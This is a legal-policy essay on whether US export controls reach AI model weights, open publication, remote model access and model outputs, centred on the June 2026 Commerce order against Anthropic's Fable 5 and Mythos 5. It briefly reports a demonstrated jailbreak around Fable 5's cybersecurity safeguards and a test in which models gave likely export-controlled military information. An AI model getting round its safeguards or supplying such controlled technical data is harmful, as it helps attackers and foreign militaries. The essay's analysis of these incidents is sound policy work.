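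Selling access to a model does not publish its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic in the dispute over its Fable and Mythos models. That seems too generous, because users never received the weights and so could not pass them on.

### Whether the first upload is an export

A Californian developer's weights are a US-origin item subject to the EAR until the developer publishes them. Putting them on a public website lets people abroad download them, which looks like a transmission out of the United States. If the weights count as published only once the upload is complete, the upload might be an export that BIS could require a licence for.

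The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included official questions and answers about the EAR, one of which asked whether a researcher needs a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign publisher. BIS answered no, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question" (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, online copy). The answer was the same wherever the researcher worked or had done the research.

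Those questions and answers are no longer in the regulations, but the current text follows their logic. A manuscript is outside the EAR when its author sends it to a foreign editor, even if it has not yet been accepted. In 2016 a commenter observed that a company could apparently remove a controlled item from the EAR by publishing it, and BIS confirmed that published items are not subject to the regulations. The government took the same position on AI in January 2025. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the new rule, states that the rule does not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The better view is therefore that a first upload needs no licence.

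The steps before the upload are less safe. If the developer sends an unencrypted copy to a hosting company in Paris a week before the launch, that transfer does not make the weights public. The developer could compare the host to a journal's editor, but BIS does not list hosts among the recipients who qualify. This matters little in practice while no control-list entry covers weights. It would matter more if BIS sent the developer an is-informed letter about a model it was about to publish, because BIS could then require a licence for private transfers abroad. Whether BIS could also stop the publication would depend on whether a court still accepted the reasoning in the old answer, and the developer might delay publication to avoid testing that.

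### Published code that BIS still controls

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. The older one covers encryption software on the control list. This software stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it is publicly available object code and the matching source code meets conditions set elsewhere in the regulations. Those conditions now require at most a notice to the government.

BIS also treats paper and electronic copies differently. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, while the same code in electronic form is subject to the regulations unless it qualifies for release. The distinction made some sense for a program of a few pages that a reader could retype. It would be useless for weights, because Qwen3-8B would fill about eight million pages at a thousand numbers per page.

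The second exception, which BIS added in January 2020, is the closer parallel to model weights. It covers firearm-making files posted online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. A person can study such a file, but its main use is to make a machine do something, and much the same is true of weights. BIS could use similar wording to keep published weights above some threshold subject to the EAR.

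Because both exceptions use the word "remains", they preserve American jurisdiction over items that would have been subject to the EAR anyway, but do not create it for a file that a foreigner wrote and posted abroad.

### Bernstein and Junger

The free-speech objection to controlling published weights comes from litigation over encryption in the 1990s. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the cases in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it. He sued after the State Department, which then controlled encryption, refused him permission to share the source code or the paper describing it.

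The district court held that Bernstein's paper and source code were both speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It also suggested that object code was protected. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but its ruling covered only source code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, and that source code does not lose its protection because a computer can also run it.

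That opinion is not a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, and according to Rozenshtein, the government settled before the rehearing. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. In that case, which also concerned export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But that protection does not rule out all restrictions. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covers source code for unlocking DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and burdened speech only incidentally.

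### Are weights speech?

Supporters of First Amendment protection start from these cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in comments to the Commerce Department that officials may have to tailor any policy on open models to the First Amendment (CDT 2024). Supporters argue that a researcher who may publish the code that trains a model should also be able to publish the trained model, which other scientists need to check and extend the work.

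An essay in Lawfare makes the larger claim that language models are "pure speech", because they are made from expression and are models of expressive activity. If that is right, a restriction must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies partly on the audience's right to receive information, an argument that does not depend on whether a model has something to express.

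Rozenshtein answers that weights function as instructions to a machine. An engineer who knows Python can read the source code of a small model, but nobody can understand its weights without running the model or applying heavy computational analysis. Rozenshtein also argues that weights do not count as speech just because people can learn from them. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the *Junger* decision. Kerr wrote that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works, but that this does not turn padlocks into speech. Rozenshtein responds to the suggestion that weights are a kind of scientific data by arguing that they are mainly used to run the model, even if they also record something about the training text.

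Several later writers take a similar view. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, argue against First Amendment protection for weights, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The law professor Alexander Tsesis disputes the claim about pure speech on different grounds. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), he contends that machine output lacks the intention and consciousness behind human speech. If a model's output is not speech, the case for treating its weights as speech is weaker.

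Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, because weights are much more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel left out of its ruling, than like Snuffle's source code. But the argument protects the government less than it first appears to. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players, and answers that most people use models through hosted services. Hosted services are little help to a researcher who studies a model's internal workings, or to a hospital that cannot send its records to someone else's server.

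The reason for the restriction could matter as much as the nature of the file. If BIS controls a model because it can break into computer networks, the concern is with function, and *Corley* helps the government. A court would be more suspicious if BIS controlled a model because it explains how to make a pathogen, since the concern would then be with what the model tells people. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is consistent with this distinction. It rejects the idea that a chatbot's answers are communications from one human to another, but does not claim that weights are entirely outside the First Amendment.

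### A licensing regime with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any regime for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected, but they give this caution some support by classing restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

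The standard American model for such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. The court hearing the case then had to rule promptly. A similar rule for weights might give BIS thirty days to review a model. The developer could publish if BIS missed the deadline, and BIS would have to persuade a judge to block publication.

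Ordinary export licensing does almost the opposite. The applicant must wait for permission, and the Export Control Reform Act removes the usual route for challenging an agency's decision in court. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption controls partly because they lacked *Freedman* safeguards.

Adding procedural safeguards would burden the government fairly little if weights turn out not to be speech, and might keep the regime from being struck down if they are. Courts could still overturn individual refusals, because even with good procedure BIS would need a strong enough reason to suppress protected speech in each case. Judges would also have to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence in a few weeks, knowing that a mistaken release could not be undone.

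### A publisher abroad

A foreign company publishing from its own country has a much weaker constitutional claim than an American developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A Chinese laboratory publishing from Beijing, for example, could not rely on *Junger*.

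A foreign developer would seldom need to publish its weights to escape the EAR, because the regulations are much weaker against it. An American's unpublished weights are subject to the EAR by origin, while a foreigner's are subject only if they contain enough controlled American content or a direct product rule covers them. BIS has withdrawn the only such rule it wrote for weights. An American order may also matter little to a foreign company. On 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence and, according to an article in Lawfare, advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

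Americans who want a foreign model have First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda mailed from abroad only to people who asked for it. The ruling protected the recipient's rights, even if the foreign sender had none. An American who downloads a Chinese model, or hosts a copy for others, could make a similar claim if the First Amendment covers model weights.

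Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that in 2026 some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. Export controls could stop an American from sending such a model out of the country, if it were subject to the EAR, but the government would need some other power to stop it from coming in.

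### Could BIS narrow the exclusion alone?

BIS wrote section 734.7 and has amended it several times, most recently in 2024. It added the exception for gun files by regulation, and the Act lets it make such changes without public comment. The first step, adding an exception for some class of published weights, would therefore be procedurally simple. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government in its *Recommendations* to monitor open models and preserve the option of restricting certain future classes of weights. In August 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending their voluntary review programme to open-weight models, which were then exempt. That programme is separate from export licensing.

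It is less certain that the change would survive in court. Mark and Scher argue that such restrictions would need new legislation under the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise agency actions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine is unsettled. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the President had imposed under an emergency powers statute. But the Justices disagreed about what the doctrine means and even whether it exists, according to Hunton's *Special Analysis*. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* reports that the dissenters thought it does not apply to foreign affairs, a view that would help BIS if a majority adopted it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's recent decisions leave the federal government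 a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models.

BIS would be in a stronger legal position than the President was in the tariff case, because the Export Control Reform Act expressly covers exports of software and technology. A narrow exception for models with a demonstrated military use, written like the one for gun files, appears to be within its power. A licence requirement for every large open model would be much harder to defend. Controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, according to an essay in Just Security. If a developer wants anyone to be able to download a model, a licence that depends on the recipient amounts to a ban on publishing. A court could reasonably expect Congress to have authorised such a requirement explicitly. Even if Congress did so, the First Amendment objection would remain.

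### Cases B and C

The two Chinese companies that publish their weights trained them in different countries on different makes of chip, but that difference no longer matters once the weights are public. Neither company needs a US licence to publish, and nobody needs one to pass the files on. If the companies' own licence terms forbade redistribution, the weights might not count as published under section 734.7, but they would still be outside the EAR while they stayed abroad, because no current rule connects them to the United States.

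The exclusion matters more for Americans who handle the files, because a copy on a server in Virginia is physically in the United States and would be subject to the EAR if it were not published. If BIS removed large published models from the exclusion, an American site hosting the case B weights might need a licence to let people abroad download them. But the Chinese company could offer the same file from a server in Malaysia, so foreign users would lose very little.

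To reach that second server, BIS would also have to restore a direct product rule for weights. It would then be claiming that a person in Brazil who forwards a public Chinese file to a friend in Argentina is making a reexport under US law.

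## Whether remote access to a model counts as an export

For years, American companies sold foreigners access to closed models on the understanding that the EAR did not cover this service, because BIS had told cloud providers so. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could use two of its Claude models. If remote access is an export, US controls could apply to anyone abroad who uses a model running on an American server, regardless of who developed the model.

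### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which is particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities, was meant for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was a version for general use, with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks.

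On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

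Anthropic understood the order as a demand to suspend all access by foreign nationals. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. The quoted sentence may have covered some Americans anyway, because if using a model from Paris is an export to France, the user's citizenship doesn't matter.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what led to the controls. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A White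 House official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, while nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift them.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

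Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls entirely on June 30, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. None of the listed commitments concerns users' nationality or location. Commerce appears to have used an export control to obtain safety commitments that no statute let it demand directly.

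### How an is-informed letter works

Several of the EAR's controls depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (section 744.22) requires a licence to send any item subject to the EAR if the sender has "knowledge" that someone intends it for a military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or certain other places. The control dates from January 2021.

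An exporter with no such knowledge can normally proceed. Under paragraph (b), however, BIS can inform a company that particular exports carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in such a use. The company then needs a licence, whatever it knew before. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the Commerce Control List.

BIS has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), these letters have typically named specific counterparties that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and have often preceded broader public rules. They are private and take effect without public comment. The essay says that using such a letter is not new, but that the breadth of the Anthropic letter is unprecedented.

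### The two authorities

Lutnick cited paragraph (b) of section 744.22 as one of his two grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it sees a problem with the geographic scope, because the section is tied to named countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

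Commerce could answer that diversion can start anywhere, since a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account opened in Portugal and an online provider has little means of finding out. That risk would justify strict checks on customers, and perhaps a licence requirement for whole regions where BIS had evidence of diversion. But nearly any item sold online carries some risk of diversion, so requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis would make the list of countries almost meaningless. The argument is especially weak for a Canadian employee whom Anthropic had already vetted.

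The other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. This is a more natural basis for a worldwide requirement because it concerns a kind of technology rather than a kind of customer. But the Act sets out a process for deciding which technologies qualify. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they read the section as requiring and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

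The two grounds partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since the regulation provides for a private letter and the statute has no list of target countries. Both give Commerce power only over exports, reexports and transfers. If a foreigner who asks Fable 5 a question does not receive an export, the order could have covered the weights but not Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic might have tried reading the licence requirement as covering only the models' weights. The sentence that Bloomberg quoted requires a licence for exports of "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention access. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign researchers, including some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. But a company facing criminal penalties had little reason to risk relying on the narrow reading,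 and the June 26 letter suggests that Commerce did not share it. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that he would now "permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model".

### The argument that access is a release

Suppose a Brazilian lawyer, living in Texas on a work visa, asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. To treat this as a deemed export, Commerce has to establish the following:

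1. Fable 5 is technology, or source code, that is subject to the EAR.
2. Releasing it to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export.
3. By sending a prompt and reading the answer, the lawyer has inspected or received the technology in Fable 5, as a release requires.

If a lawyer in São Paulo used a model hosted in the United States, the Commerce Department could rely on the ordinary definition of an export, but it would still have to explain how the model had been transmitted when only an answer crossed the border.

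The regulations contain the rules on deemed exports and releases, and the model's American origin brings it under the EAR, but whether the model is technology is less certain. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's test for technology is whether it is needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not name any such item. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind. Commerce can fairly reply that weights and architecture make up the model, and that BIS had treated weights as technology in 2025. That would answer the objection, but it makes it harder to treat remote access as a release, because the lawyer receives neither the weights nor the architecture.

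### What BIS had told cloud providers

The last step also conflicts with three advisory opinions that BIS issued between 2009 and 2014. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That conclusion would not cover sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions for using the service. BIS also wrote that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, whereas in 2026 Commerce expected Anthropic to separate foreign users from Americans.

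That opinion does not fit AI perfectly. It concerned customers who brought their own data and a provider who could not see what they ran. An AI developer supplies the model, and much of the value of the answer comes from what the model has learned. BIS also warned that different facts might change its conclusions.

The 2011 opinion concerned foreign employees who maintained a cloud provider's systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), BIS found that the provider did not need deemed export licences for them because it was not exporting the customers' data. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, by Learn Export Compliance, notes that the provider might still need a licence if the employees could see other controlled software or technology. That would probably apply to an Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights. Commerce therefore had a stronger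 case for controlling access by some of Anthropic's staff than by its customers.

The closest match to remote model access is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company had asked about an online store whose customers used full-featured software on the seller's servers and never downloaded it. BIS again found no export of software. The foreign user "sends its data to the cloud for processing" and gets the processed data back. BIS reached this result even for encryption software that would otherwise have needed a licence for some government customers. Remote use of Fable 5 looks much the same as the transaction in this opinion.

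One sentence in the 2014 opinion helps Commerce. BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", though not of software, and did not say when. The sentence could cover a service that returns controlled technical information to its user. Applying it to a model that stays on the server is harder, because BIS would have to treat customers who only use the model as if they had received it.

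Advisory opinions are not regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its position. But all three were still on its website at the end of June 2026, and companies had built their businesses around them. BIS could also have taken a different position in its 2016 rule on definitions, part of which dealt with cloud computing, but it clarified the test for a release without bringing cloud services under the EAR. A release occurs only if someone actually reveals controlled information to the foreign person. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* explains that briefly seeing an item, or having theoretical or potential access to it, is not necessarily enough. A customer who reads Fable's summary of a contract learns very little about how Fable works.

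The EAR's treatment of object code supports the same conclusion. A company in California can give a foreign employee a program's object code without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay asks why the possibility of extracting a model's abilities through its answers should count for more. If anything, the comparison favors Commerce, since the employee has a complete copy of the program and the Fable user has no part of the model.

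The House also acted as though BIS lacked this power when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had it.

### Distillation

The government's best reply is that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without transferring the file. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers were distilling its models. If developers can use enough answers to reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, Commerce could argue that the answers reveal the technology piece by piece. It could also argue that the exemption for object code is a specific choice about software and does not determine what counts as a release of technology.

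The distillation argument has some force against a customer who collects answers on a large scale, but much less against a lawyer who wants a contract summarized. One summary reveals almost nothing about the model. The lawyer could request a million more, but BIS has said that this sort of potential access may not be enough to count as an export. A control aimed at distillation would presumably limit the volume of use or single out suspicious accounts, whereas Lutnick's order applied from the first prompt. The known dispute was also about a jailbreak, which gives a user dangerous answers without requiring anyone to copy the model.

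### Outputs as controlled technology

Another way to apply the EAR to a model's users is to treat the model's outputs, rather than the model itself, as the export. If a model gives a foreign user working instructions for making a controlled radar component, those instructions may be "technology" under the EAR, and the provider has clearly sent them. Rozenshtein suggests that outputs that help someone carry out a cyberattack could also qualify.

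Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that because the definitions depend on what information is for, it should not matter whether an engineer or an AI system produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, worked with an expert on the State Department's weapons export rules to test models from four leading US developers, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably be subject to those rules in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was right, so the test shows that models can produce text of a controlled kind, but not how useful that text would be to a foreign army.

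The essay argues that a model's answers can fall under the EAR even though models learn largely from public text and published information is outside the EAR. Its reasons are that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not itself a publication. The essay also concludes that when a user in China asks an American model a question, the company running the model is the exporter. The 2009 opinion held that a computing provider is not the exporter when a customer exports the results of its computing, but that customer was sending its own results onward, whereas the user in China is the recipient. Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model.

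The theory avoids the weak step in the access argument, because the user clearly received the answer. If the theory is correct, American developers may already be exporting controlled technology without knowing it. They cannot easily prevent this, because whether an answer needs a licence can depend on the user's nationality and location and on whether the same information has appeared elsewhere. A licence requirement limited to specified kinds of answer would be easier to defend than a ban on access.

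It does little to justify the June order. Lutnick named two models but no outputs or related controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they could be. Even then, Commerce would be requiring a licence for harmless answers, such as contract summaries and recipes, to stop a small number of dangerous ones, most of which nobody had yet asked for.

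The argument for controlling particular outputs is the most convincing of these, and the argument for treating all access as a release is the weakest. If BIS wanted a general control, it could state one explicitly. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish technical thresholds that every developer could check. Companies would then know which models concerned the government, but publishing a threshold would not by itself turn access into an export.

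### Congress and the lawsuit

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick came from both parties. Besides asking about the legal process, they requested the evaluations behind the decision and the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before acting, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The question about other models matters because cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 would achieve little if they could download a model with the same abilities.

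Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed some of these points before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He said that evaluating models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

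Kessler also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the President's June executive order. That process is officially voluntary, and under it developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler's answer partly supports that complaint, because a company that fears a sudden shutdown may cooperate even if it thinks the letter would be unlawful.

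A court could have settled whether remote access counted as an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable's outputs were "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, protects from some controls. Commerce had not relied on the sanctions statute, so the second argument would have mattered mainly if the government had changed its legal basis.

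Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The judge never decided that question or whether access is an export. The next challenge could easily end the same way, because BIS can withdraw a letter before most courts can rule on it.

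### Foreign models

Lutnick's order bound an American company over models it had developed in the United States, so jurisdiction over the models was easy to establish. A foreign developer that received the same letter could first dispute whether its weights are subject to the EAR, because section 744.22 applies only to items that are. BIS no longer has a good argument for jurisdiction over the French company's weights in case A, which were trained and stored in France, because it has withdrawn the direct product rule for weights.

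If the French company instead rents servers in Virginia to sell online access, its weights are physically in the United States and subject to the EAR while they stay there. BIS could require a licence before the company sent them back out of the country. If access is also an export, BIS could require a licence for every customer in Brazil, and even for customers in France, although the company, the model and the user were all French. Under the older view of cloud services, BIS could not require a licence for those customers' access. The company could avoid the problem by serving them from Paris, though this would cost money and might limit its computing capacity.

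The published weights in cases B and C are outside the EAR even on an American server, so an is-informed letter could not stop an American host from selling foreigners access to them. The theory about outputs might still apply to the host. An answer that a Chinese model generates in Virginia is new information, and it is not public just because the weights are. If the answer contained controlled technology, the American host could be the exporter.

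In case D, the Singapore laboratory trained its model partly on the outputs of a US model. If access is an export, BIS could order the American provider to cut the laboratory off, which might slow work on its next model. To control the weights the laboratory already has, BIS would have to show that some of the outputs were controlled US technology and that the finished weights contained enough of it to exceed the limits on US content. That would be very hard to show if the laboratory had collected ordinary answers about mathematics and programming.

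## Controls on what US persons may do for foreign developers

Suppose the French company in case A employs an American sales manager, who arranges to send the company's weights to a military-intelligence agency in Venezuela. The weights are not subject to the EAR, so the company needs no licence from BIS, but the sales manager does, because section 744.6 of the EAR applies to what US persons do, wherever they are and whatever the item. The section would not apply if a French colleague in Paris made the same arrangement.

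Controls on US persons avoid the hardest question about foreign models, which is how weights made abroad come under US jurisdiction. International law has long accepted that a state may regulate its own citizens abroad. But these controls bind only US persons, so a foreign developer can give the work to someone else.

### The listed end uses

The Export Control Reform Act limits this power to a few subjects. In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them as weapons of mass destruction, missiles, foreign military intelligence, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and complete factories for chemical weapons ingredients. Congress has since widened the part on military intelligence to "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The list includes neither AI nor chips, so BIS has to connect any control on work for a foreign developer to a listed subject.

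The control is older than the Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) already required a licence when a US person exported or reexported an item knowing that it was for nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries. Military intelligence came in with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids US persons to "support" any of the following without a licence:

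- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries
- missiles in certain countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, outside a group of partner countries
- a military-intelligence end use or end user in China, Russia, Venezuela or another of the countries that section 744.22 covers.

The EAR define a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. This definition therefore excludes ordinary tank brigades and civilian spy agencies.

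BIS denies an application if the work would make a material contribution to the weapons on the list, and it applies a presumption of denial to work for military intelligence. The section does not apply where another department already requires a licence. An American who trains a targeting model for a foreign army might instead have to apply to the State Department, whose arms export rules cover some services to foreign militaries.

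### Support and knowledge

Support includes shipping an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a country, and facilitating either. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed use or user. BIS's examples include buying, storing, using, servicing and financing. The provision on contracts, services and employment matters most for AI, because a developer usually needs an engineer's work more than anything she could ship. An American who helps a Chinese military-intelligence unit over a video call to fix a failing training run is supporting it, even if she sends no file and the unit trains on Huawei chips.

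A US person needs a licence only if she knows whom she is helping. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. The words "know may assist" lower the bar further, because the help need only be capable of benefiting the listed user. Taken literally, they would cover almost anyone who publishes useful code, since some army's intelligence staff may well use it. The rule is workable only if it requires knowledge about a particular project or customer.

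BIS can also require a licence for a US person's activity that "could involve" support for a listed end use, either by sending that person an is-informed letter or by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. If an official gives an individual notice orally, written notice must follow within two working days. BIS used public notice for its controls on chipmaking.

### The May 2025 statement on training

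On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule on model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a warning about training in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement begins with BIS's determination that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in Country Group D:5 countries or Macau.

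The statement warns exporters who supply chips to a cloud provider knowing that it will train models for companies headquartered in those places. It also warns cloud providers that start using chips they already hold for such training, and US persons who provide any support or perform any contract, service or employment knowing that it may assist such training. It separately warns foreign companies that BIS may add them to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if they have not violated the EAR.

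It is less clear what a US person has to know for the control to apply. The sentence that introduces these activities covers them only where there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence. But the item on US persons mentions only knowledge that the training is for a company headquartered in a D:5 country. Lawyers have summarised the two passages differently. CM Trade Law, a law firm's blog, describes the trigger as knowledge that companies from China, Russia and other embargoed countries will use the model. The National Law Review article limits it to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* also ties the US-person control to those uses.

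An American who trains a translation model for a Shanghai publisher needs a licence under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading she needs one only if she knows, for instance, that the publisher is buying the model for a military-intelligence unit. The narrow reading is better because the introductory condition applies to the whole list, and a policy statement cannot add a new end use to a regulation.

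The statement may still make it harder for an engineer to argue that she never considered a military use. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* says that although the guidance is not a regulation, it gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. But knowing that models in general have military potential is different from knowing that a particular model will probably go to a military-intelligence unit.

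The statement sets no minimum amount of training compute, so it could apply to a student's small model as well as a very large one. It covers only training and does not mention running a finished model.

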